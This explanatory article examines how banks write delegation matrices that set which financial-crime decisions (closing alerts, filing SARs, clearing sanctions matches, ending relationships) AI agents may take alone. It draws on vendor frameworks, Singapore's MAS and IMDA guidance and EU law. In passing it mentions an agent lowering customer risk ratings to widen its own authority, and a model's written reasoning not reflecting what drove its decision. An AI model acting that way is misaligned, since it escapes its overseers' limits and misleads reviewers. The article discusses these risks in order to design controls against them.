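# Which financial crime decisions banks let AI agents take alone

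## What does a bank have to decide when an alert comes in?

Banks must by law monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, which is the passing of criminal proceeds through the financial system so that they look legitimate. They must also keep money from reaching people and companies on sanctions lists, and they look for fraud. Software raises an alert when a transaction or customer fits a pattern the bank has set it to catch, and someone then has to work out whether the alert points to a real problem.

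Banks now give part of that work to AI agents. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model that uses tools and records to carry out a task in several steps, ending in a recommendation or an action. It can pull a customer's account history, compare it with the bank's policy, write up a finding and, where the bank permits it, close the alert. A bank records these permissions in a delegation matrix, a table showing what an agent may do and what a person must do for each kind of determination. A determination is a decision that settles a question about an alert, a customer or a payment, and a single alert can lead to several.

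### One alert from start to finish

Dana Whitlock, an invented customer, runs a small catering business in Ohio. Over eleven days in June she deposits $9,400, $9,100, $9,600 and $8,900 in cash into her business account. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a business day, and a customer who splits up deposits to avoid that report commits an offence called structuring. Whitlock's bank has a rule that flags repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, and her fourth deposit triggers an alert.

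Deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to report anything, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects financial crime reports. The bank must report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged the deposits to evade the $10,000 reporting rule, so somebody has to look at the context.

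In first-level review, an analyst quickly checks the alert and either closes it or escalates it to someone with more authority. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds a third option, which is to keep monitoring the activity without opening a case. The analyst has the rule that fired, the transactions around it, the customer's file and the bank's guidance on how to interpret such signs. Whitlock's deposits rose the same way last June, during wedding season, so the analyst would close the alert if nothing else had changed. But this year she wired most of the cash within two days to a company she had never paid before, so the analyst escalates the alert.

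An investigator now opens a case and begins second-level review, the fuller investigation. The US examiners' manual from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators agree common standards, describes this work in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970). The investigator searches the account systems, the customer's file and outside sources such as the news, then writes down a conclusion and a recommendation. The investigator does not have to prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job.

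The recommendation goes to a person or committee that makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report a bank must send to the authorities when it suspects financial crime. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The count starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, which may be well after the software flagged it. Nobody at the bank may tell Whitlock about the report.

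The bank decides separately whether to keep the customer. It might hold the next wire, limit cash deposits or close the account. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing accounts after repeat SARs, and to involve senior management and legal staff. A law enforcement agency may ask the bank to keep an account open, but the bank makes the decision. According to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80 percent of banks in communities along the south-west border had closed customer accounts.

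### Name matches and customer reviews

A sanctions alert is narrower and more urgent. Suppose Whitlock sends $2,000 to an Ivan Petrov, and a sanctions list includes that name. A reviewer compares birth dates, addresses and nationalities, then clears or confirms the match, usually while the payment waits. Many of these matches come from common names and spelling differences between languages, which older matching software handles badly.

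In customer due diligence, a bank checks who a customer is, who owns it if it is a company, and what the account is for. The bank does these checks when the account opens and repeats them later. A reviewer decides whether the file is complete, how risky to rate the customer, and in the worst case whether to refuse or end the relationship. Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, cite figures from the data vendor LexisNexis that put about two thirds of compliance costs in due diligence and identity checks, with transaction monitoring and case management making up most of the rest.

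### What a wrong decision costs

| Determination | Whom an error harms | Can the bank undo it? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert at first level | Victims of the crime; the bank, if a regulator finds out | It can reopen the alert, but the money has probably moved on | Rarely, unless the bank re-checks closed alerts |
| Escalate an alert | Investigators, and the cases that wait behind it | Yes, by closing the case | Yes, the investigator |
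| Close a case without a SAR | Victims; law enforcement, which loses a lead | It can file late | Rarely |
| File a SAR | The customer, whose name enters government files | Hardly, since the authorities already hold the report | Almost never |
| Hold a payment or restrict an account | The customer, and whoever was waiting for the money | It can release the funds but not repair a missed payroll | The customer, at once |
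| Refuse or end a relationship | The customer | In principle, though the customer may have gone elsewhere | The customer, who may never learn the reason |
| Clear a sanctions match | The public; the bank, which may have broken the law | Not once the payment has left | Only if another bank or an authority catches it |
| Confirm a sanctions match | The customer and the payee | Mostly, after a delay | Both parties to the payment |
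| Rate a customer's risk too low | Victims, because the bank watches the account less closely | Yes, at the next review | Not before then |
| Rate a customer's risk too high | The customer, who faces more checks | Yes, at the next review | The customer sees the questions, not the rating |

The two errors that matter most are missed cases and wrongful adverse outcomes. A missed case is an alert that the bank closes as harmless when it should have investigated or reported it. A wrongful adverse outcome is a decision that harms a customer who did nothing to deserve it, by refusing them, closing their account, freezing their funds or stopping a payment. Customers complain about wrongful adverse outcomes, but nobody complains about a missed case, and the customer who benefits from one has every reason to keep quiet.

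A mistaken suspicious activity report (SAR) fits neither description well, because it concerns the customer directly but the customer cannot contest a report that the law keeps secret. US law also protects banks from civil liability for reporting, so a bank in doubt has more reason to file than not to.

Banks may also be keeping fewer records of missed cases. The FFIEC manual tells banks to document decisions not to file, but FinCEN's newer 2025 guidance states that no such requirement exists and that a short statement is enough in most cases. Missed cases can come to light through a regulator. According to RegTech Analyst's *What FCA's 2025 fines mean for AML compliance*, a trade article with vendor input, the UK cases that year included transaction monitoring that had failed to detect suspicious behaviour.

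### Why most alerts are harmless

Monitoring rules are deliberately broad. A rule that flags structuring will also flag caterers during a busy June, and the FFIEC manual lists house sales, inheritances and gifts as ordinary events that can trigger an alert. Since few customers launder money, even a decent rule will mostly flag honest ones.

People in the industry usually estimate that about nine in ten alerts are harmless. Tyler Allen, chief executive of the compliance software vendor Unit21, gives that figure in *What's actually holding compliance teams back from AI* (2026). Among sources with nothing to sell in this market, *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates of more than 95 percent. An undated paper hosted by the payments network Swift gives a range of roughly 70 to 95 percent, says that 2 to 10 percent of alerts end in a report,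 and warns that data on the subject are hard to collate.

None of these figures measures a known set of banks, and the number depends on what one counts. The compliance software vendor Napier AI, summarising a Government Accountability Office report, describes a large community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation and nine to a SAR, so by that count almost all the alerts were false alarms. SARs are much more common among alerts that banks have already turned into cases. The law firm Sidley, in *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020), cites a Bank Policy Institute finding that banks filed SARs on 42 percent of those alerts.

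The usual figure has at least one clear exception. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move funds through their accounts. The rule-based system it was compared with already had a yield of 61 percent on live alerts, at 211 alerts a month. The new system reached 89 percent at 302 a month. A bank with a queue like that has few harmless alerts for an agent to clear.

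All of these rates also depend on the judgement of the people who closed the alerts. If an analyst closes a real laundering case, it is counted as a false positive. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, from an association of global banks called the Wolfsberg Group, distinguishes precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be suspicious, from recall, the share of all known suspicious activity that the system catches. The claim that nine in ten alerts are harmless is about precision, which a bank can measure fairly well. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the crimes that went undetected.

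Even so, first-level closing is the first candidate for automation because the work is repetitive, most of the evidence is in the bank's own records, the usual decision favours the customer, and the bank can reopen an alert. At the community bank above, about 99 percent of alerts ended at this level. A bank cannot simply set its software to produce only as many alerts as its staff can handle, because examiners check that alert volumes are not, in FFIEC's words, "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". It can, however, change how it monitors. The Wolfsberg Group urges banks to move from rules-based programmes to newer methods, including machine learning, and says the old "drag net" approach led to low-quality reports.

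The same numbers make an agent's work hard to check. If 95 of every 100 alerts are harmless, an agent that closes all of them without reading any is right 95 percent of the time. To judge whether an agent is any good, a bank has to check how it handled the other five.

### Doing the work and holding the decision right

Whitlock's investigator gathered the evidence, wrote the analysis and recommended a SAR, but had no authority to file one. That authority is a decision right, the power to make a particular decision, which the bank grants to someone in its written policy. Banks separated doing a task from holding the decision right over its result long before anyone proposed giving either to a language model.

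The FFIEC manual tells banks to put in writing which people or departments are responsible for spotting unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, filing it, and monitoring what happens afterwards. Small banks may give several of these steps to one employee, but they still have to write down who does what. Where a committee decides, the bank needs a defined way to settle disagreements. The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes to the monitoring system. The manual still introduces a report form that became mandatory in April 2013 as new, so the text predates today's AI agents by years.

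Banks had also let software clear activity that no one reviewed. A rule that triggers an alert at $8,500 in cash lets an $8,000 deposit through without anyone looking at it, and some banks also suppressed alerts that scored below a threshold. The people who set these thresholds decided in advance what would go unreviewed. An agent that closes alerts judges each case individually, which is a real change, but a smaller one than if people had previously reviewed everything.

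### What an AI agent adds to rules and scores

A rule checks a condition, while a scoring model trained on past cases turns many features of a transaction into a number that the bank uses to rank or suppress alerts. This can save a lot of review work but miss many suspicious cases. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a literature review, cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51 percent but detected only 80 percent of suspicious cases. Combining many signals into one score also tends to average away a single alarming one, according to *The third era of alert adjudication*, which Chartis Research wrote with Silent Eight. Silent Eight sells AI agents for this work, but the point about averaging is true regardless of its involvement.

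Agents can work with material, such as free text, that rules and scores mostly leave out. According to the US Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026), older machine learning predicts from structured records, while language models suit free text, and financial institutions are trying them on case reviews, news searches and drafts of SARs. In Whitlock's case, an agent could read her file, look up the company she paid, compare this June with last June and write the note the analyst would have written.

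Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype with a Danish crypto start-up and tested it on trades in digital collectibles. In one example, an alert had flagged a buyer's account only because it was new. The agent's case note described repeated back-and-forth trades with the same seller over 30 days, at a steady $60 to $65 each, below the level that triggers identity checks. None of this was in the original flag. The prototype left the deterministic checks to ordinary rules, and it was not running in a bank.

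Allen argues that the written note makes agents easier to audit than scoring models, since an examiner can read the reasoning and disagree with it. That is partly right, because a reviewer can check facts such as whether the wire to the new company happened. But a language model can get facts wrong or write a plausible explanation that did not drive its answer, so the note needs checking, and being readable is not enough to make the result trustworthy.

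How much a bank gains from an AI agent depends on whether the agent is also allowed to make the decision. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* puts the gain at 15 to 20 percent when AI only assists investigators. McKinsey claims a gain of 200 to 2,000 percent when agents carry cases through to the end and people step in for exceptions. It advises banks on such projects and bases both figures on its own experience, so the higher estimate deserves little weight. It is still plausible that banks gain more when agents decide, because an analyst who must read and sign every closure saves only the time it took to gather the evidence.

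## How is a delegation matrix for AI agents written?

If banks gain most when an agent may also decide, each bank has to write down which decisions the agent may make. Dana Whitlock's cash deposits led to at least four decisions: whether to escalate the alert, whether to file a SAR, whether to hold her next wire, and whether to keep her as a customer. Each decision gets its own row in the matrix because the consequences of an error differ.

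The bank then splits the rows by alert type, customer risk rating and amount of money. Ten determinations, six alert types, three risk ratings and three bands of money make 540 possible rows, which is too many to keep up to date, so the bank merges rows that would get the same answer. The matrix also needs a last row for cases the others don't cover. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a sensible default for that row, which is to block any new action for which the organisation has no approval policy.

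The columns are tiers that range from no use of the agent to the agent acting alone. The bank authorises one cell in each row, and that cell contains the conditions.

### Five levels or four

The fullest public set of tiers comes from the vendor Unit21. In *Progressive autonomy*, Perelman (2026), who leads the company's product marketing, describes five levels that customers can choose from.

At the lowest level, No AI, the analyst investigates and decides every alert by hand. At Start Review, the agent waits until an analyst starts it, and the analyst checks its output before deciding. Perelman justifies this slow start by citing automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a system that is usually right. At Auto Review, the agent runs as soon as an alert arrives, so the evidence is ready when the analyst opens the case. At Recommendation, the agent also proposes closing or escalating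 the alert, and the analyst approves or overrides the proposal. At Auto Close, the agent closes certain low-risk alerts itself, and a person checks a random sample of them afterwards.

At four of these five levels, the analyst does less and less of the work but still makes every determination. Auto Close is the only level where the agent makes some of them. Perelman writes that every level above the first keeps a human in the loop somewhere. That is true of the queue as a whole, but at Auto Close a person reads an individual alert only if it falls in the sample.

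Customers set the level separately for each queue, a list of alerts of one kind. A bank may have years of past decisions to test the agent against for one alert type, and almost none for a type it introduced last month. Perelman gives the example of a team that runs Recommendation on the familiar type and Start Review on the new one at the same time. She says most teams spend one to two months at Start Review before they let the agent run by itself. A later section covers the proof needed to move a queue to the top level.

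A queue is still a coarse unit, because the same list of cash alerts can include a caterer with $37,000 in deposits and a currency dealer with $3 million. Unit21 says on its product page that customers can also set the level by use case and by risk tier, which is closer to the rows of a real matrix.

That product page has four levels, in which the agent surfaces findings, then completes the investigation, then recommends an outcome, then closes clear low-risk cases alone. It looks like the five-level version with No AI removed, but the recommendation level is different. In Perelman's version, nothing happens to an alert until an analyst approves. On the product page, a person approves while "sampling rather than reviewing every case". If an analyst checks one recommendation in ten, the other nine probably go through without review, which would make this level a form of auto-close.

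Elsewhere on the same page, Unit21 tells buyers that a person reviews every agent's action before anything closes, which does not fit a scale whose top level is automatic closing. This is probably just loose marketing copy, but if a bank copied the four levels into its policy, its staff could disagree about what that column means.

### The same drift in Sardine's papers

Sardine, another vendor of fraud and compliance software, started with a stricter rule. Its *The Agentic Oversight Framework* (2025) requires a person to approve every review the agent performs, which in effect sets every decision in the matrix to Recommend. The company models this on the four-eyes principle, the common banking rule that two people must approve a decision, with the agent taking the place of one of them.

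Sardine's earlier paper advises teams to begin with the agent as a co-pilot and says that, once they trust it, they may let it decide certain lower-risk alerts while a compliance officer reviews a sample. By 2026, Sardine's *How to deploy trustworthy AI agents for financial crime* treats autonomous decisions as one of two standard modes instead of an exception. Co-pilot mode is for complex investigations, and Fully Autonomous mode is for high-confidence "green" checks or low-risk alerts, which the agent resolves without anyone stepping in.

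Sardine's description joins high confidence and low risk with "or", although confidence is a property of the agent and risk is a property of the alert. An agent can be very confident about a decision that would be disastrous to get wrong. A bank that adopted Sardine's wording would have to choose which condition allows the autonomous mode, or require both.

A matrix also needs separate verbs for finishing the work on an alert and making the final decision. The 2025 paper counts alerts that agents "resolved" although, under the framework, a person made each final decision. Without separate verbs, a manager can accurately report that an agent resolves most of a queue even though an examiner would correctly find that it makes no decisions.

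It is also safer to name the levels in words than to number them, because documents that a bank's project team might plausibly use together number them differently. Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, calls its fully automated IT tickets Tier 1. In IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a vendor's guide to putting agents under banks' existing rules for checking models, Tiers 1 and 2 are the most critical systems and human checks are mandatory. Unit21's first level uses no AI at all.

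### What banks and public bodies have published

No bank appears to have published its full matrix for financial crime work. The closest public example is an account of agent limits that the Singaporean bank OCBC and its private-banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, contributed to IMDA's framework. Bank of Singapore's agents now draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, using tax filings, company reports, property papers and dividend statements. Each agent does one narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. Agents run only when a predefined workflow calls them, and they have no authority to make decisions. People check the assessed documents and approve the final memo.

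Unit21 would call this Auto Review. The example covers a due diligence task that has little in common with a queue of thousands of alerts, so it doesn't show how OCBC handles alerts.

IMDA offers a scale with four degrees of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action, and at the second, they approve significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, their approval is needed only at critical steps or when something fails, and at the fourth, they only observe, with audits afterwards. The scale is meant for any industry, so a bank still has to define which of its decisions are critical.

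In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names HSBC, JPMorganChase and OCBC among the eight companies that developed it with MAS. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint first verifies which registered agent made the request, then compares the proposed action with the institution's own rulebook and produces one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Fintech News Singapore explains that "observe" means the action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring.

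Those four outcomes are close to tiers, but SAFR leaves the rulebook to each institution, so the large banks behind it have published a way to enforce a matrix but not a matrix itself. SAFR is also not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit to making it mandatory when asked whether that could happen.

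MAS sets broader expectations in its guidelines on AI risk, issued in October 2026, which cover all financial institutions and call for clear accountabilities in proportion to risk. They take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful.

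The Wolfsberg Group would be the natural body to write a model matrix, since its members are global banks that face this problem. The guidance on its *Resources* page includes 2022 principles for AI and machine learning and its two statements on monitoring. The group writes there that it is increasingly focused on moving responsibly from generative to agentic AI, but none of the listed titles is about agents. By the group's own summary, its 2025 statement rests on validation, on weighing model risk against financial crime risk, and on explainability. These bear on whether a system works, but they do not help much with who should have the right to decide once it does.

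### What each cell has to contain

Choosing a tier is the quick part. A cell that contains only the word "Recommend" gives an examiner nothing to check.

Exclusion rules come first because they limit the tier. An exclusion rule sends a case to a person whatever the agent concluded. Unit21 says that its agents escalate when they meet ambiguity or have low confidence. This is useful but doesn't replace exclusion rules, since an agent that has misread a file may still be confident. Exclusions work best on facts that ordinary software can look up, such as an earlier SAR on the same customer. Similarly, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, another of IMDA's cases, lets a programmer approve a type of command in advance but requires approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

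Every cell also needs an owner, who should be a person. When asked who is accountable if an agent gets a case wrong, Perelman answers, "Your team is", which is correct but too vague for a policy. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking*, a consultancy's advice to UK banks, asks whether the bank can trace accountability for an agent's outcomes to a named owner, and warns that pointing to the model will not satisfy a regulator. Singapore Law Watch's opinion piece *The AI threat is already within banks* compares an agent with no named owner or written scope to an unauthorised employee.

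IBM and Sardine both make the first line accountable, meaning the business units that do the work each day. In IBM's model, risk and compliance staff set the standards and challenge the results, and internal audit checks both groups. Within the first line, the best candidate for owner is whoever would have the authority to make the decision without the agent. This follows from IMDA's rule of thumb that nobody should be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a head of monitoring who cannot file a SAR should not be able to let an agent file one.

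The owner does not need to understand the software in detail. PwC Singapore, in describing its own report-drafting agents to IMDA, makes one person responsible for whether the use is appropriate and properly overseen, and leaves prompts, model changes and monitoring to the team that built the system. A vendor cannot own a cell. Under the new MAS guidelines, institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

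The next step is to define the evidence log. Sardine's list is a good start: each screen and data source the agent opened, each rule or model it consulted, its reasons, who accepted or rejected the result, and when. IBM would add the prompts and tool calls. The record of what the agent fetched deserves more weight than its stated reasons because, as IMDA cautions, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The log should also identify the version of the matrix in force that day, so that a reviewer a year later can tell whether an agent broke its limits or the limits changed.

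Finally, the cell needs a way to switch the agent off, and the hard part is handling the alerts it was closing. Suppose an agent closes 2,000 alerts a month alone. Unit21 estimates that an analyst spends 15 to 30 minutes on an investigation, so switching the agent off would create 500 to 1,000 hours of work a month, enough for three to six full-time analysts whom the bank may no longer employ. An owner who cannot staff the queue will hesitate to use the switch. It helps to have an intermediate step, such as moving the agent from auto-close to recommend, and to write down in advance who will review the extra alerts.

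Software has to enforce these limits as well. Instructing an agent never to file a report is weak protection, and IMDA advises organisations to block the tool instead. An agent that may not file SARs should have no login for the filing system. SAFR's checkpoint enforces limits on actions that are sometimes allowed, and a bank can place it in front of a vendor's existing agents by intercepting their outgoing calls, according to Fintech News Singapore.

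Such limits are easier to write for narrow agents. Sardine now recommends "atomic agents", which each replace one investigative skill, and chains them so that evidence comes before conclusions. Axelsen and colleagues had built their Danish prototype similarly, with separate agents for investigating, detecting anomalies and reporting. Each agent worked within permissions and thresholds and passed cases to the next agent or to a person through structured handovers. The system logged every step.

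Giving an agent a bounded role, such as reporting, does not settle which decisions it may take alone. The prototype's case note on the digital-collectibles trader ended with a suspicious transaction report "ready for submission" to the authorities. Drafting a report and submitting it belong in different rows of the matrix. The matrix should also name who sets the escalation threshold, because that threshold determines how many alerts a person sees. When Axelsen and colleagues applied a general risk-tolerance threshold, the system escalated few cases, and they expect to keep discussing the right setting with regulators.

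### A worked example

The matrix below, including every threshold, is an illustration for Larkfield Bank, an invented mid-sized US bank. Whitlock is one of its customers. Larkfield uses five tiers. *Off* and *On request* correspond to Unit21's first two levels. At *Prepare*, the agent gathers evidence and drafts documents without proposing an outcome. At *Recommend*, it proposes an outcome, and at *Alone*, it makes the determination.

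| Determination | Tier | A person takes over when | Owner | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a cash alert: low-risk customer, up to $50,000 | Alone | The customer has an earlier SAR or another open alert, wired the cash to a new payee, or has gaps in the file | Head of monitoring | Alert stays open; team leader gets it after two working days |
| Close any other first-level alert | Recommend | An analyst decides every one | Head of monitoring | Same |
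| Escalate a first-level alert | Alone | The agent has escalated 60 alerts that day | Head of investigations | Remaining alerts wait for analysts |
| Close a case without a SAR | Prepare | Always | Head of investigations | Case stays open; owner gets it after ten working days |
| File a SAR | Prepare | Always | BSA officer | Deputy takes over on day 20 of 30 |
| Clear a sanctions match | Recommend | A reviewer decides every one; two do so above $10,000 | Sanctions officer | Payment stays on hold; on-call reviewer gets it after two hours |
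| Confirm a sanctions match | On request | Always | Sanctions officer | Same |
| Hold a payment for suspected fraud | Recommend | A fraud analyst decides; above $25,000 the on-call manager does | Head of fraud | Payment goes out after 30 minutes; above $25,000 it waits for the manager |
| Lower a customer's risk rating | Recommend | A reviewer decides every one | Head of due diligence | Old rating stands |
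| End a relationship | Off | Always | Chair of the exit committee | Account stays open |

For every row, the system logs all the items described above, and the owner or a named deputy can move the agent to a lower tier at any hour without asking the technology department. These two rules are written outside the table because they apply throughout. Any determination not listed in the table is treated as Off.

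The first row shows how the exclusions work. Whitlock is a low-risk customer and $37,000 is under the limit, so the agent could have closed her alert alone if not for this June's wire. The wire went to a new payee, which takes the alert out of the agent's authority even if the agent finds a good explanation for it. The other cash and transfer alerts are set to Recommend, where the agent reviews the material and an analyst is responsible for the result.

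Larkfield lets the agent escalate alone because an investigator will see the case next and can close it. A needless escalation wastes the investigators' time, so their head owns this row of the matrix even though another team does the work. The daily limit of 60 escalations protects her staff if the agent starts flagging everything as suspicious. When the agent reaches the limit, analysts decide the rest of that day's alerts themselves, and she finds out why it was reached.

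The two rows on closing a case and filing a SAR stop at Prepare. Wrongly closed cases rarely come to light, so Larkfield wants the investigator to reach a view before reading a machine's. The agent assembles the file and leaves the conclusion blank. For a SAR, the agent drafts the narrative, and the BSA officer or someone on that officer's staff signs it. US banks must appoint a BSA officer to run their anti-money-laundering programme. Unit21 also does not let the agents in its product file SARs. Some of the decisions in the matrix are also subject to legal requirements.

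Clearing a sanctions match releases money that the bank cannot get back, so that decision cannot be marked Alone. But comparing birth dates and addresses is tedious, most matches are harmless and a payment is waiting, so it helps to have the agent recommend a decision and show the evidence. Confirmed matches are rare and serious, so the officer works the file first and asks the agent for specific searches.

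The row on risk ratings needs the most care, although it looks the dullest. A low rating is one of the conditions for auto-close in the first row, so an agent that could lower ratings alone could widen its own authority, one customer at a time, without anyone deciding to allow it. For the same reason, no agent at Larkfield can edit a threshold or an exclusion rule. Drafters who consider rows separately will miss the dependencies between them.

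Ending a customer relationship is set to Off because a bank of this size might do it a few dozen times a month, so an agent would save little time, and because it may be the worst thing the bank ever does to a customer. There is more disagreement about whether agents should also be barred from holding payments.

### Tiers that follow the agent's skill

The most common mistake in writing a delegation matrix is to start from the test results and give the agent the most authority on the queues where it was most accurate.

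Suppose an agent wrongly clears 1 in 200 sanctions matches and wrongly closes 1 in 50 cash alerts (both rates are invented). Cash alerts would still be safer to delegate, even though the agent is four times as likely to make an error on them. Over 1,000 decisions of each kind, the agent would wrongly close 20 cash alerts, some of which the bank could reopen. It would also release five payments to people on a sanctions list, if every wrong clearance were a true match, and the bank would recover none of that money.

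Dayos avoided this when it sorted its IT tickets. Before launch, according to IMDA, the company scored each ticket type on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. None of those scores measures how good the agent is. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60 percent of tickets, on its own, with audits every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as corrections to accounting settings, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not touch the last 10 percent, which includes security changes.

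A bank's queues probably would not sort as neatly, because a failed password reset is obvious to the user who requested it, while a missed laundering case has no such user to notice it. Dayos calls its lowest tier fully reversible, but very little financial crime work is. The scoring still applies, but banks will have to be strictest when they score reversibility.

The agent's skill does belong in the matrix, but at a later step. IMDA separates the factors that make an error more likely from those that make it worse, and the agent's accuracy affects only how likely it is. Larkfield's drafters therefore set a ceiling for each row based on the harm an error would do. Test results then determine how far below the ceiling the agent starts and how fast it moves up. An excellent score on sanctions matches can move the agent from On request to Recommend, but no further. Perelman makes part of this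 distinction when she separates how capable an agent is from how much of its output a team will act on unchecked. But a queue moves up her ladder on verified performance, and she restricts the agent to low-risk case types only at the top level. A ceiling on every row would limit the agent by risk earlier.

There can be good reasons to change a ceiling. Dayos plans to reconsider some of its forbidden tickets as safeguards improve. If a bank found a way to recall a payment after release, it should raise its sanctions ceiling even if the agent had not improved.

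### Recommendations that nobody answers

A delegation matrix needs a rule for recommendations that arrive when no reviewer is available. Suppose that on a Friday evening the agent recommends clearing Whitlock's $2,000 payment to Ivan Petrov, and the reviewer has gone home. If the matrix has no rule for this, the case-management software will apply its own, perhaps a default that an engineer picked during installation.

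The standard advice is to deny an agent's proposed action by default, which IMDA recommends when the human supervisors are unreachable. This works for Whitlock's payment, where the agent proposes to release the money. The system denies the release, and the payment stays on hold until someone can look at it. But if the agent responds to a fraud alert by proposing to hold a wire, denying the hold lets the wire go out, possibly to a thief. Whether the rule stops a payment or releases it therefore depends on how somebody phrased the agent's action.

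So the default should state what happens to the money or the customer's position, as in Larkfield's last column, where the payment stays on hold, the old rating stands or the account stays open. Each default also has a downside that its owner must accept in writing. Larkfield lets fraud holds on payments up to $25,000 lapse if no one responds within 30 minutes. It will lose some money that way, but no customer will miss a rent payment because an analyst didn't respond in time. Another bank could reasonably keep those payments on hold.

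Silence can also count as approval without anyone deciding that it should. On the recommendation rung, this happens if a person reviews only a sample of cases and the rest go through. It can also happen when an analyst facing 300 recommendations at the end of a shift accepts them in bulk. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond, since a very low override rate or very quick responses may mean that nobody is reading the recommendations. A good agent handling easy alerts would also get few overrides and quick responses, so neither measure is conclusive. To tell a good agent from careless review, a bank can add a few known bad recommendations to the queue and count how many its analysts catch.

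## Which decisions does the law keep for people?

Larkfield's drafters barred their agent from ending customer relationships because they thought it wise. Banks in the European Union will have less choice from 10 July 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) starts to apply. It replaces anti-money-laundering rules that each member state had written into its own law, and its Article 76(5) lists decisions that need a person. US law has no such list. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, once told a bank that software could file certain SARs without anyone investigating first.

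### The EU's list

Article 76(5) lets banks adopt decisions that result from automated processes, or from "processes involving AI systems", if they meet the conditions in points (a) to (c). The conditions apply even when an agent only recommends refusing a customer and an analyst agrees, because that process involves an AI system. A bank therefore can't avoid them by moving a row of its matrix from Alone to Recommend.

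Point (b) matters most to anyone drafting a matrix. It covers any decision to "enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship", to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or decrease customer due diligence. An occasional transaction, such as a one-off money transfer, is one for somebody with no continuing relationship with the bank. Each of these decisions needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result.

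The list includes decisions in a customer's favour as well as those against, so an agent may neither accept nor refuse a customer alone. If Larkfield were an EU bank and Dana Whitlock's June wire led the agent to propose closer checks on her, a person would have to take part in that decision, and in any later decision to relax the checks. Point (b) covers favourable decisions, which a rule meant only to protect customers would not need to do, because its aim is to get decisions right whoever benefits, and taking on a money launderer is also a mistake.

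### How much intervention is enough

Article 76 does not define "meaningful". The closest guidance is from 2018, when the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines for an older law on automated decisions. Under those guidelines, a token sign-off does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary and an Approve button would probably fail that test, as would a junior employee who needs a manager's permission to disagree.

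The law is less clear on whether a person must review every listed decision before it takes effect. Some digital banks open accounts in minutes with no employee involved, and recital 150, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that banks should be able to automate individual decisions. This gives some support to a less strict reading, in which a person steps in only when something looks wrong or the customer complains.

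The lighter reading fits the operative text poorly, though. Point (b) requires intervention in "any decision", and point (c) separately gives the customer a right to challenge, so a reviewer who acted only on complaints would add nothing to point (c). Checking a sample also falls short, because if a person checks one new account in ten, the other nine get no intervention. A bank that wants to be safe should plan for a person to be involved in each listed decision. That will be expensive for account opening, where most applicants are ordinary people with ordinary documents.

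### Does closing an alert "maintain" a relationship?

Closing an alert is not on the list of decisions the law keeps for people. But Whitlock stays a customer when the bank closes her alert, so one could call closing it a decision to maintain the relationship. If a court agreed, letting an AI agent close alerts alone would be unlawful throughout the EU.

The phrase "enter or refuse to enter into or maintain" is ambiguous. If "maintain" goes with the first "enter", the list includes keeping a customer. If it goes with "refuse to", the list includes ending a relationship but not continuing one, and the problem for auto-close disappears. The regulation's other language versions have equal legal force, so a court would compare them.

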